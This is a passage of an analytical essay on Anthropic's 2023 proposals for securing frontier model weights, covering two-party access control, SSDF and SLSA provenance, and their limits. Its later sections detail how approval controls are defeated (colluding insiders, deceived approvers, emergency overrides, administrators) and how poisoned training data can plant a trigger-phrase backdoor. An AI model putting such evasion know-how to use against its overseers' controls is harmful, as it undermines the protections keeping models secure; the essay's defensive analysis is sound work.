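# Anthropic's 2023 proposals for securing frontier AI models, and what became of them

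## What Anthropic proposed in July 2023, and against which threats

On 25 July 2023, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Frontier Model Security*, a post on how to protect frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, from theft and misuse. The post proposed that nobody at an AI company should be able to enter sensitive systems without a colleague's approval. It also proposed that companies build models under existing standards for secure software development, and that they cooperate with government on security much as banks and other operators of critical infrastructure do. Anthropic meant these recommendations for every developer of frontier models, including itself, and suggested that governments might eventually make some of them compulsory.

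### What a thief would be stealing

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model's output is good. At the end of 2023, Claude's weights were stored in a single file of about a terabyte, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told the outlet that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect that file.

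Nearly all the expense of a model goes into producing this file, which a person can copy. In a study of weight security, RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights avoids that expense and, by RAND's account, needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, to run the model. The computing power costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

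A stolen copy also escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, log what customers do, and close accounts. None of these safeguards apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo that training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Anthropic (2023) conceded in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that safeguards of this kind can "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for 1% of the cost of training the model. The RSP is Anthropic's published set of rules for protecting models as they grow more capable.

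The developer also can't take back a stolen copy. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix a flaw for every user at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, explains that such fixes don't reach copies held by others, in its discussion of models whose developers release the weights on purpose. The survey's reasoning suggests that theft could be worse than deliberate release. A thief has no reputation or license to lose. And while a company that plans to publish weights can first filter dangerous material out of the training data or test how easily others can retrain the model, a company that never meant to publish may have done neither.

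Exfiltration means copying data out of the systems meant to hold it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented exfiltration of model weights by thieves as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its sources for that count concern Meta's Llama, which leaked in March 2023, four months before Anthropic's post, and a model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak shows that anyone has broken into a closed laboratory's store of weights. The lack of public cases is still weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since a competent spy would not announce one and the victim might never notice it.

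### Outsiders, hijacked accounts and insiders

RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins. It found that attackers had already used the great majority of them against real targets of some kind. The attacker's starting position matters most for understanding Anthropic's proposals.

An outside attacker starts with no access and has to break in, perhaps through an unpatched software flaw or a supplier whose code runs inside the company's systems, and may not need to impersonate anyone.

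An attacker who hijacks an account logs in as a real employee and can open whatever that employee can. The attacker may have tricked the employee into giving up the password, cracked it, or found it exposed. The employee has done nothing disloyal and may not know the account has been hijacked.

Malicious insiders are employees, so they have passed the hiring process, hold valid credentials and have work reasons to be near the weights. RAND's examples include staff who accept bribes or give in to extortion, and people whom an adversary steers into a job at the company. In one such case in AI, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding had taken thousands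 of pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China. He took documents rather than weights, but he did it through the kind of insider access that worries AI companies.

RAND's 32 interviewees, from government, the security industry and AI companies, largely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else, including how feasible the more exotic attacks are. A login check doesn't stop an insider, or an outsider who already has a working password. Requiring a second person to approve each request hinders both, which partly explains why Anthropic put that rule first.

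### The premise

Anthropic wrote that advanced models "have the potential to upend economic and national security affairs within and among nation ..." and concluded that companies must secure frontier models and research to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies." It gave no example of the harm it had in mind and did not say which model would first need such protection.

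Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supplied the example when he testified before a Senate subcommittee, also on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he told senators that within two to three years AI systems might fill in the missing steps in making biological weapons, which then took rare expertise. He said Anthropic had added protections to Claude, but bad actors could get around a responsible company by building their own AI, repurposing an open model, or stealing one from a company's servers. The next day, Anthropic described the research behind the warning in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its model and found the danger probably small at that point but growing fast. Together, the three documents make a more complete argument than the security post alone: the protections on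 Claude work only while Anthropic controls the weights.

GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reports that Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading AI companies' models.

A stolen model adds little if freely available ones are nearly as good. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat later in 2023 that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, because the open-source community was catching up fast and people knew how to train models. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks. Anthropic was concerned with frontier models, and more with keeping powerful technology from spreading to the wrong people than with protecting its own intellectual property. By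 early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a thief would gain a head start of some months. But if the newest model is the first that can really help someone build a weapon, a theft would do the most damage during those months. Falcon's point therefore weakens Anthropic's premise but does not refute it.

### The three proposals

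Anthropic called two-party control "necessary to secure advanced AI systems." It compared this to a vault that opens only with two keys held by two people, and pointed to similar review rules in manufacturing, food, medical devices and finance. Under its proposal, no one has persistent access. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time.

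Anthropic applied the rule to "all systems involved in the development, training, hosting, and deployment of frontier AI models." That includes the machines on which researchers run experiments, the code that trains a model, and the servers that handle customer requests, as well as the places where the weights are stored. Yet when Anthropic described the design in practice, it wrote only that no one should have persistent access to "production-critical environments," a phrase it did not define. It is unclear whether an ordinary research cluster counts as production-critical, which makes a large difference to how much daily work the rule affects at a company with many researchers.

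Anthropic also claimed that major technology companies already used the rule widely, against both the most advanced attackers and insiders, and that even young AI companies without large budgets could adopt it. The post contains no evidence for either claim.

Anthropic next proposed that companies apply secure software development practices to building models. It named two existing sets of practices as the gold standard: the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US standards body NIST, and Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry scheme for proving how a piece of software was built and from what. The company argued that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to producing and deploying software, so the practices should largely carry over. It said they would create a chain of custody, letting people trace a model in use back to the company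 that made it. That helps more against tampering and false labels than against someone who copies the finished file. Anthropic called the combination a "secure model development framework" and encouraged NIST to extend the SSDF to cover models.

In three sentences in the body of the post, Anthropic recommended treating the AI sector as "something akin to" critical infrastructure, but only in how closely companies and government work together on security. It did not ask the United States to declare AI companies critical infrastructure outright, although later shorthand might suggest that it did. Its model was financial services, and it gave the example of designating frontier AI as a special sub-sector of the existing information technology sector. The purpose was for companies to share information with each other and with government agencies, so that all of them could better resist well-resourced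 attackers.

Anthropic also listed "the research that feeds into" the models among the things to protect, but its measures suit research less well than weights. A company can keep weights, which are one large file, locked in a few places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that research findings are small and spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Someone can reveal one in conversation. The main defense the study recommends is compartmentalization, which means splitting up knowledge so that few people hold all of it, and the July post does not mention it.

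### From voluntary steps to rules

Anthropic wrote that many of the measures could start as voluntary arrangements, but that "in time it may be appropriate to use government procurement or regulatory powers" to compel companies to comply.

As a middle step, Anthropic proposed that governments refuse to buy from AI companies and cloud providers that had not adopted two-party control and the development standards. Its precedent was Executive Order 14028 of 2021, which led to federal purchasing guidelines on secure software. Software firms then invested heavily to keep their government contracts. Anthropic expected the procurement requirements to reach well beyond firms that sell to government, because many frontier developers rent their computers from American cloud providers, which would have to follow the rules. The timing is a little unclear because the post's summary places procurement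 and regulation together at some later time, while its main text says that procurement requirements could come "in the near term."

Amodei went further before the Senate subcommittee that day. He proposed no initial voluntary phase and said frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" in how they store their systems.

### What the post left open

Anthropic referred to "the most advanced threat actors," to insider risk and to "highly resourced malicious cyber actors," but never said which of them its proposals should be able to stop. A control that defeats a criminal gang may fail against an intelligence service, so nobody can judge whether a company has done enough without knowing which attackers it is supposed to stop. Anthropic also proposed no dates, no measure of success (such as the share of systems under two-party control) and no outside body to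 check companies' claims. Government buyers would presumably have done some checking under procurement rules, but Anthropic did not describe any.

Anthropic also recommended practices that it had not finished adopting. The post opens by describing them as steps that Anthropic "is in the process of implementing," and near the end it lists two-party controls, SSDF, SLSA and other practices that the company "is implementing." In his testimony, Amodei said the company was "moving to implement" them. Anthropic did not say how far along it was, so the post gives no baseline for measuring later progress. The company added that more capable models would require protection beyond these recommendations.

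On 21 July, four days before the post, Anthropic and six other companies agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to restrict access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September, eight weeks after the post. The RSP did name attackers, saying that for Anthropic's next level of models, groups without state backing should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states should be unable to do so without significant expense. The policy's last page links to "Frontier Model Security" beneath a list of security commitments that includes multi-party controls, SSDF and SLSA.

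## How two-party control works and where it fails

The protection two-party control gives depends on whether the second person understands the request and feels free to refuse it, and on whether there is another way to reach the model's weights without approval.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that Alice, an engineer at an AI company, has to repair a damaged copy of a model's weights. Her account can't normally open the storage system that holds them, but she is on a list of people who may request access. Google calls this "eligible membership" in a June 2026 description of how it protects its production services. An eligible member has none of a role's powers until a colleague approves a temporary grant.

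Alice files a request that names the system, the role she needs and her reason. In a basic version, she types the reason as a sentence. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google on giving people no more access than their work needs, recommends a structured reason, such as the number of a bug report or a customer's case. Software can then check that the case exists and concerns the data Alice wants to open. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google accepts only a reason that refers to an emergency in progress.

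The system also has to verify that the request comes from Alice. A password proves little, since a thief may have it. Companies therefore also check the device she is working from or require a physical security key, as Anthropic does in the system described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Next, a colleague decides whether to approve the request. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes this step in JIT Access, a tool for granting temporary access on Google Cloud. The colleague, Bob, gets an email with a link, opens the application, and sees the resource, the role and Alice's justification. He either approves the request or ignores it. If he approves, a second email tells Alice that she has access. Bob's login needs the same protection as Alice's, because an attacker with both passwords could request access and then approve it.

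The grant should be narrow and short. At Google it typically expires in less than a day, so nobody has to remember to cancel it. Most Google employees also can't log in to production machines directly and have to send commands through a "safe proxy," a program that carries out a fixed set of commands on their behalf. The proxy can immediately run a harmless command, such as listing how much computing power a service is using, but it holds a risky one, such as deleting files, until another person approves it. Google configures the target systems to accept calls only from the proxy, which logs every command. For the most critical services, a security team later reviews each grant to confirm that it was valid.

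### Precedents, from vaults to missile silos

Among Anthropic's precedents for two-party control, the two-key vault is close to what it proposed, but the manufacturing, food and medical-device standards mostly concern quality and involve one person checking another's work or records. Its finance example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, requires American public companies to keep controls over their financial reporting. These rules support the idea that having a second person check catches mistakes and some fraud, but they weren't written to stop spies from copying files.

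The US military's rule for nuclear weapons, which the July post did not mention, is a closer match. A missile silo crew must turn two launch keys within a short time of each other, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The rule also covers maintenance and storage. The U.S. Air Force's 2020 instruction on nuclear weapons safety, *DAFI91-101*, sets up "no-lone zones" that nobody may occupy alone. If two padlocks secure an entrance, no one person may be able to open both.

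The Air Force is strict about who counts as the second person. Each member of the pair must know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Each must also be certified under a program that screens for reliability, and two people with only interim certification can't form a team. A guard who controls entry to a no-lone zone can't pair with someone inside it. Personnel must report a violation whenever a lone individual had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. This reporting rule would suit model weights well, because a thief can steal a file by copying it, which leaves nothing visibly missing.

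Under the nuclear rule, an airman's partner watches the work and has a duty to stop a wrong act, but with access approval, the approver reads a few lines, clicks a button and goes back to their own job. Google's safe proxies are closer to the nuclear rule, since a second person can approve each risky command as it comes up.

Anthropic claimed that major technology companies already used the rule widely, and Google's account supports this for Google. Google reports that most of its production services have the strictest form of these controls, and that employees cannot access the most critical services alone even in an emergency, with a single exception for lockouts. Google first built a central system to monitor and authorize direct logins, then removed most people's ability to log in at all. Some services still have exceptions, which Google records in a risk register. The account describes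 how the controls are designed but not how often they have stopped anyone, so it is better evidence that a large company can run them than that they defeat what Anthropic called "the most advanced threat actors."

### Why access approval needs code review

Programs also open the weights. A server that answers customers' questions has to load the model, and no colleague approves each load. The program uses its own account, which Google calls a service identity, and cryptographic credentials that prove this identity to other systems. If a single engineer can change the program, that engineer can add a few lines that send the weights somewhere else without filing an access request, so Bob doesn't get an email.

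Google therefore requires a second person to review code as well. *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains how the company enforces this on Borg, the system that runs its software. An engineer other than the author must approve most changes. A build system isolated from the employees who use it then turns the code into a working program and signs a record of what went into it. When someone tries to start the program, Borg checks that record against the service's rules before issuing any credentials. Without this check, an engineer could submit one version for review and run another. Settings go through the same review, because changing a setting can redirect data as effectively as changing code. Google has since put the key concepts into SLSA, the industry scheme that Anthropic recommended.

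Access approval and code review each leave a gap that the other fills. If a company requires only access approval, any programmer who can deploy software alone can reach the weights through that software. Code review doesn't stop an administrator from logging in to the server and copying the weights directly. Anthropic's post listed two-party control and secure software development as separate proposals, but a company that adopts only one gets much less than half the benefit.

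Code review is harder to apply to research. Google acknowledges that some work does not lend itself to human review before deployment, "notably iterative development of machine learning code," and refers to alternative controls without describing them. Its 2026 account adds that the full checks can slow down experiments, and gives the example of an experiment that involves no sensitive data. An AI company often can't keep experiments away from sensitive data, because they may use the weights it wants to protect. Anthropic's proposal also covered research systems, where changes are frequent and waiting for a reviewer is most disruptive.

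### What a second person adds, in numbers

In an invented example, fifty employees have standing access to a company's weights, and each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in any year, independently of the others. The chance that no account is compromised that year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one, which is enough without two-party control, is therefore about 39%.

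With two-party control, an attacker needs two accounts, one to make a request and another to approve it. If each of 50 accounts independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 39.5%. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 30.6%, which leaves about 9% for two or more. On these assumptions, two-party control removes more than three quarters of the risk.

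The 9% is too high in one respect, because it includes years in which an attacker takes over one account in January and another in November, although the attacker needs both at once. If takeovers come at random times and the company detects and ends each one within a month, the chance that two overlap during the year is only about 2%. Two-party control therefore protects a company much more if it notices intruders quickly.

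In other respects, 9% is far too low, because an attacker who holds one account can ask others for approval. If each approver is fooled one time in ten, and the attacker can try five approvers before anyone raises the alarm, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about 41% of single-account takeovers succeed. Including the cases in which the attacker takes over two accounts at any time in the year, the yearly chance of a break-in is about 21%, so the rule cuts the original risk only by about half.

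If the first refusal freezes the account and alerts the security team, the attacker gets only one try, and the chance of success drops from 41% to 10% even if approvers get no better at judging requests. This works only if approvers report requests that look wrong. If Bob ignores an odd email without reporting it, nobody else learns of it, and the attacker can try the next colleague.

### More approvers, different approvers and emergencies

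Companies that want more than one approval can use m-of-n approval, in which any *m* people out of a group of *n* must agree. They can also choose approvers from another team, so that the people who request access can't approve it. The table uses the same invented figures for these variants. The first results column covers attackers who take over every account they need at some point in the year, and the second covers attackers who take over one requester's account and then deceive approvers.

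| Rule | Yearly chance that enough accounts fall | Chance that one taken-over account deceives its way in |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 39% | No deception needed |
| One approval, from anyone among the 50 | 9% | 41% |
| Two approvals, from anyone among the 50 | 1.4% | 8% |
| One approval, from a separate group of 5 | 2% | 41% |

In each case the attacker can ask five approvers. The table leaves out mixed attacks, such as taking over two accounts and deceiving the owner of a third, so the two-approval rule is a little weaker than it looks.

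A separate group of approvers greatly reduces the first risk because the attacker has to break into one of five particular accounts. It doesn't by itself reduce the risk of deception, and five people who handle everyone's requests may get tired of reading them and may understand the work less well. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for people who review access after the fact. A teammate has the context to spot even a well-disguised action, such as repeated visits to a resource that the job doesn't need, but may be a friend of the person under review. At Google, teams review their own emergency access, while a central group looks for signs of a break-in across the company, since an intruder who moves from team to team may cause only one or two odd events in each.

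Every version also needs an emergency way around it, because if the approval system fails, nobody can get in to repair it. Engineers call this "breakglass" access, after fire alarms. Barrett and colleagues advise restricting it to the team that keeps the service running, allowing it only from particular rooms with extra physical security, monitoring every use, and testing it regularly. Google makes one exception, for a complete lockout. It keeps the necessary keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything an employee does with them. The Air Force also allows exceptions to the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security, but not for war exercises.

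People may start using the emergency route because it is quicker, and an attacker can claim or cause an emergency. Google's code checks also have an emergency override. When a developer uses it, the system saves a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The notice makes a theft hard to hide, but it does not stop one already under way.

### How the control fails

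Two insiders who work together can satisfy the rule. Barrett and colleagues say multi-party authorization protects against "unilateral" insider risk, meaning one person acting alone. The rule still makes conspiracy harder, because an insider has to find a willing colleague and risks approaching one who reports the offer. If the system picks the approver at random, the insider can't arrange the approval in advance. The military uses other safeguards along with pairs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) says its measures provide no absolute assurance against an unauthorized act, and calls for layers of them so that fewer single failures are enough to allow one.

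An insider may not need an accomplice to steal the weights. Alice's job requires her to open them now and then, so she can request access for a legitimate task, have Bob properly approve it, and copy the file while she is there. The 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP did not require its security standard for that year's most capable models to stop insiders who can request this kind of access. Logs are less useful if the grant gives Alice free use of a machine. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record such sessions, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to interpret. They recommend narrow commands that each do one thing, so that the approver knows what Alice will do and the log records what she did. A command that repairs the damaged file without showing her its contents would remove her reason to open it.

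Approvers can also stop paying attention, or feel unable to refuse. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a suspicious request from a manager or senior colleague, or from someone standing over the engineer's desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterward, and having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. Before building the system, they say, a company should make sure people can say no, because otherwise "the system is of little value." Audits can also become rubber stamps. All this comes from experience at Google, and the chapter gives no rate at which approvers let bad requests through. The one in ten in the example above is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in fifty, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds would be about 10%, not 41%.

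The arithmetic also holds only if accounts are compromised independently, which is often not the case. If Alice and Bob use identical company laptops, a flaw that lets an attacker into one probably works on the other. For the company that ends each takeover within a month, a 2% yearly chance of an attack that compromises many laptops at once raises the risk from about 2% to about 4%. Adding approvers doesn't help against such an attack if they all use the same kind of laptop. Barrett and colleagues considered giving people a second, more secure computer for sensitive work, but found this expensive and hard to sustain. They prefer to have the person making a risky request confirm it on a specially secured phone. The phone protects against a mass compromise of computers but not against a dishonest employee, so they also require a colleague's approval.

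Automated accounts present a different problem, because a program that runs all night can't wait for a second person to approve its actions. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a program that updates a settings file on a set of web servers. If the program logs in with general access, anyone who steals its credentials controls every server and can read any data the account can reach. If the account can only deliver a new settings file, a thief can do much less. The same reasoning applies to automated jobs that move model weights between machines, which should be able to send the weights only to approved places.

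Two-party control also depends on whoever administers the approval system. Anyone who can edit the list of approvers, or mark a request as approved, can in effect act as both parties. JIT Access keeps no database of requests, partly so that an attacker can't gain privileges by breaking into one. But it works by changing the cloud's own permission rules, and an administrator who can edit those rules directly can bypass the tool. For its code checks, Google treats any change to a service's rules as a code change, which another person must review. The same principle would have to cover cloud administrators' accounts.

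Finally, a person who can touch the machine may be able to bypass the software, for instance by removing a disk. The National Security Agency (NSA) has struggled for years to control physical access. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. The agency responded with 40 security initiatives, one of which required two people for access to data centers and machine rooms. In June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40. The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the initiatives in 2016 and found the two-person rule only partly in place. At three of the four sites visited, auditors saw server racks and other sensitive equipment left unlocked. The NSA had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, so more people than necessary could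 still do serious damage.

In July 2019, Defense One (2019) reported that a watchdog had again found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, listed the same shortcoming more than eight years after the leak. These findings suggest that the rule is hard to put in place, even for a rich agency with a powerful reason to do so, and that an organization's own report that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. They don't show how well the rule works once it is in place.

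### Whether a small company can afford it

Anthropic was right that "even emerging AI labs" could adopt the approval step of these controls. JIT Access offered multi-party approval in January 2023, six months before the post. *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, an internal guide from the software company Emarsys, describes a ready-made service sold by Google Cloud that replaces permanent privileges with temporary ones, has an approval process and records each use. A small company that rents its computers can set up a similar system without building it. The main ongoing drawback is the time people spend waiting for approval.

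A young company even has some advantages over Google, because it has fewer old systems to convert and can send every access decision through one shared piece of software from the start. Barrett and colleagues point out that a single change can then add multi-party authorization to every service. Google likewise found its code checks easier to adopt because most teams already used the same tools and reviewed each other's code.

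The rest of the control takes more work. Someone has to build the narrow commands, maintain the reviewed build process, read the logs and be available to approve repairs at night. In a company of ten engineers, the approver is probably a friend of the person asking, or works for them. Barrett and colleagues say that approval by a colleague plus confirmation on a phone brings "relatively little organizational overhead," but their company could reuse its existing system for sending login alerts to phones. They say the wider effort to limit everyone's access could be "a large undertaking," and Google spent significant time on it. Anthropic acknowledged in its own post that two-party control "depends on the gamut of cybersecurity best practices to implement correctly," which is hard to reconcile with its assurance to small companies. In May 2025, with far more money than an emerging lab, Anthropic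 was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls.

Barrett and colleagues advise companies to put the strictest controls on whatever could do the most harm. For a small AI company, that means starting with the places that store the weights and the few programs that read them. This looks affordable, but it is much less than Anthropic proposed.

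## Secure development practices applied to AI models

Two-party control limits who can open a model's weights, but it is much less effective if someone can secretly change the programs that handle the weights or replace the weights file. Anthropic proposed that companies build models under the SSDF and SLSA, arguing that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to producing and deploying software. That comparison fits the code around a model and the finished weights file, but it is a poor description of training, the step that turns code and data into that file.

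### The SSDF's practices and SLSA's levels

NIST's web page *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* sorts the framework's practices into four groups. Preparing the organization means getting staff, procedures and development tools ready for secure work. Protecting the software means guarding it against tampering and unauthorized access. Producing well-secured software means releasing it with as few flaws as possible. Responding to vulnerabilities means finding the flaws that remain, fixing them and preventing similar ones. NIST describes outcomes and leaves the methods to each organization, which picks the practices that suit its risks. Two companies can therefore both follow the SSDF and have very different protection.

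SLSA is narrower and more specific. It focuses mainly on integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with software between the programmer who wrote it and the machine that runs it. The current version has separate tracks, or sets of levels, for building software and for managing its source code.

At Build Level 1, the system that turns source code into a working program also records how it did so, but anyone could forge that record. At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted service rather than someone's own computer, and the service signs the record so that anyone who checks it can detect later tampering. Level 3 also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the people who write the build instructions.

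SLSA illustrates the threats with real attacks. At the software company Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to where users downloaded the company's program. Checking the file's provenance would have shown that it hadn't come from the normal build. At SolarWinds, attackers broke into the build platform and made it add malicious code during each build. SLSA's higher levels make this kind of attack harder, though even Level 3 does not cover a dishonest administrator of the platform.

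The Source track has four levels. A company reaches Level 1 by keeping its code in a version control system, which stores each revision. Level 2 requires a permanent history, with evidence of who made each change and when. At Level 3, the system continuously enforces the company's own rules, such as requiring code to pass certain tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, a line of development the company has put under these rules. The author of the change can be one of them.

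Not every version of SLSA has required that second person. In the early alpha version, SLSA's *Security levels* required two-person review only at the top level, SLSA 4. Version 1.0 dropped all requirements on source code, so a company could reach the highest level while its programmers changed code without any review. The requirement returned with the Source track in version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). Anthropic's post recommended SLSA without naming a version or level, so a company could have followed that recommendation without reviewing code at all. The requirement for review would then have had to come from the separate rule on two-party control.

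### What a provenance record contains, and who checks it

A provenance record identifies a file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash. With modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

In the format SLSA recommends, the record also names the platform that made the file, the type of process it ran, and the settings a user supplied, such as which code repository to build from. It can also list the other files the process fetched and when the process started and finished. The platform signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record since.

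A developer can also sign the weights file directly. But a signature alone conveys only one fact, such as that the company made the file or that the file passed a safety test. The signer and the checker have to agree beforehand which fact it conveys, whereas a signed record states the fact in full.

The record has no effect until someone checks it. The checker can be the service that distributes the software, the person about to run it, or an independent monitor, and SLSA recommends using at least one of them. The checker confirms that the signature comes from a trusted platform, that the hash matches the file, and that the repository and settings are the expected ones. The last check matters because someone who runs a doctored copy of the code through the company's own build platform gets a valid signature, and only the unexpected repository reveals the attack. An attacker may also try to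 change the list of expected values, so SLSA suggests that two people approve any change to it.

Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so they can't compute the hash. The company has to check the hash on its own servers. It can keep its internal details private by giving outsiders only a signed summary of the result, but outsiders then have to trust whoever did the check.

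### One model, from data to deployment

Suppose a company applies these methods to a new model. Because training takes a long time, the computer cluster regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far, so that it can resume after a crash. Engineers later fine-tune the last checkpoint and may convert it to a more compact format. The table shows the model at each stage.

| Stage | Who signs | Who checks | Tampering the check catches | What gets past it |
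|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data-processing system signs the dataset's hash | The training cluster, before it reads the data | Someone edits the stored dataset | Harmful text already in the data at signing |
| Training code | The code repository signs a record of each approved change, and the build platform signs the finished program's record | The training cluster, before it starts the program | An unreviewed change, or a program built from another copy of the code | A harmful change that the reviewer doesn't notice |
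| Checkpoints | The cluster signs a record for each one | The cluster, whenever it resumes from one | Someone edits or replaces a stored checkpoint | Interference by the cluster's own administrators |
| Fine-tuning, conversion and testing | Each system signs a record of its output, and the testers sign the hash of the model they tested | The release system | Release of a model that the testers never saw | Bad behavior that the tests didn't bring out |
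| Deployment | The release system signs its approval | Each server, before it loads the weights | Someone swaps in another model | Someone copies the weights |

Fine-tuning and conversion each produce a new file with a new hash, so the earlier signature no longer matches. The new record has to list the old file as an input. If every record does this, the records form a chain from the deployed model back to the code and the data. The checks take little time. At an assumed reading speed of one gigabyte per second, hashing a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes, and a company can speed this up by hashing many pieces at once.

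However, SLSA does not require an unbroken chain. It rates each file independently of the files that went into it, because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had. A finished model could therefore qualify for Build Level 3 even if the checkpoint it came from had no record. Even at Level 3, the list of fetched files need only be a best effort, so a model's list could leave out some of the training data, which strongly affects how the model behaves.

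The Source track partly addresses a problem Google acknowledged, which is that fast-changing machine learning code is hard to review. A company can protect its main branch, leave experimental branches unprotected, and have its release system reject any model that came from an unprotected branch. This would keep unreviewed experiments from reaching customers, but an experimental program could still leak the company's model weights.

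### How far a model resembles software

Both frameworks apply with little change to the training code, the libraries it uses and the programs that answer customers' requests, because these are ordinary software. SLSA can also cover weights, since it can cover any fixed piece of data. Even a training run is somewhat like a build, since it turns code, data and settings into a file.

Training a model is harder to check by repetition than building software. Software developers can sometimes run the same build on two independent platforms and compare the outputs bit by bit. If the outputs match, an attacker could have altered them only by compromising both platforms in the same way. Repeating a training run often produces a different file, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100,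 because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, and every later step of training builds on the difference. Engineers can reduce this problem by forcing a fixed order, but the company would still have to pay for the whole training run again, which for GPT-4 would mean tens of millions of dollars.

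This objection weakens Anthropic's claim less than it might seem to. Some ordinary programs are hard to reproduce too, and SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds at any current level. According to SLSA, a company with closed source code that wanted its builds reproduced would have to show the code to several outsiders or run several independent build systems of its own, which would probably be too expensive. A model developer can reach the same levels as a software company without repeating a training run, but it gives up a way to detect a compromised training platform.

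A more serious difference is that nobody can review weights by reading them. A reviewer can compare two versions of a program and see which lines changed, but two checkpoints of a large model may differ in billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's extension of the SSDF to AI, warns that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, which might let hidden code run undetected. Compiled programs are also hard to read, but good provenance traces them to source code that people can read. A model's provenance includes a dataset too large for anyone to read in full, alongside the readable code.

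An attacker can exploit this by poisoning the data, which means planting examples that teach the model something harmful, such as misbehaving whenever it encounters a certain phrase. If the attacker plants them on a public website before the company collects its pages, all the hashes will match and all the signatures will be genuine. Software developers face a similar problem when a supplier's library contains malicious code. But they can usually remove the library and rebuild the program at fairly little expense, whereas deleting a poisoned example from the dataset does not change weights already trained on it. Booth and colleagues advise developers to account for the time and expense of rebuilding a model when planning how to handle a flaw, and to decide in advance when they would return to an earlier version.

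Booth and colleagues make much the same distinction. They consider the usual methods of tracking versions and reproducing results suitable for the code that defines a model. The final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and developers have trouble tracking everything that happened to the data and the model during those stages. Booth and colleagues advise developers to apply secure practices fully where possible and as far as they can elsewhere, and to document what the practices don't cover. This supports Anthropic's more modest statement that the SSDF and SLSA are "largely translatable" to models, but not its stronger phrase "almost identical."

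### The chain of custody and a stolen copy

Anthropic said the two frameworks together would let people "tie back a deployed model to the company that developed it." This is possible when whoever runs the model cooperates. For example, a cloud provider that hosts a company's model can confirm that it received the exact file the company released and that nobody has changed it since.

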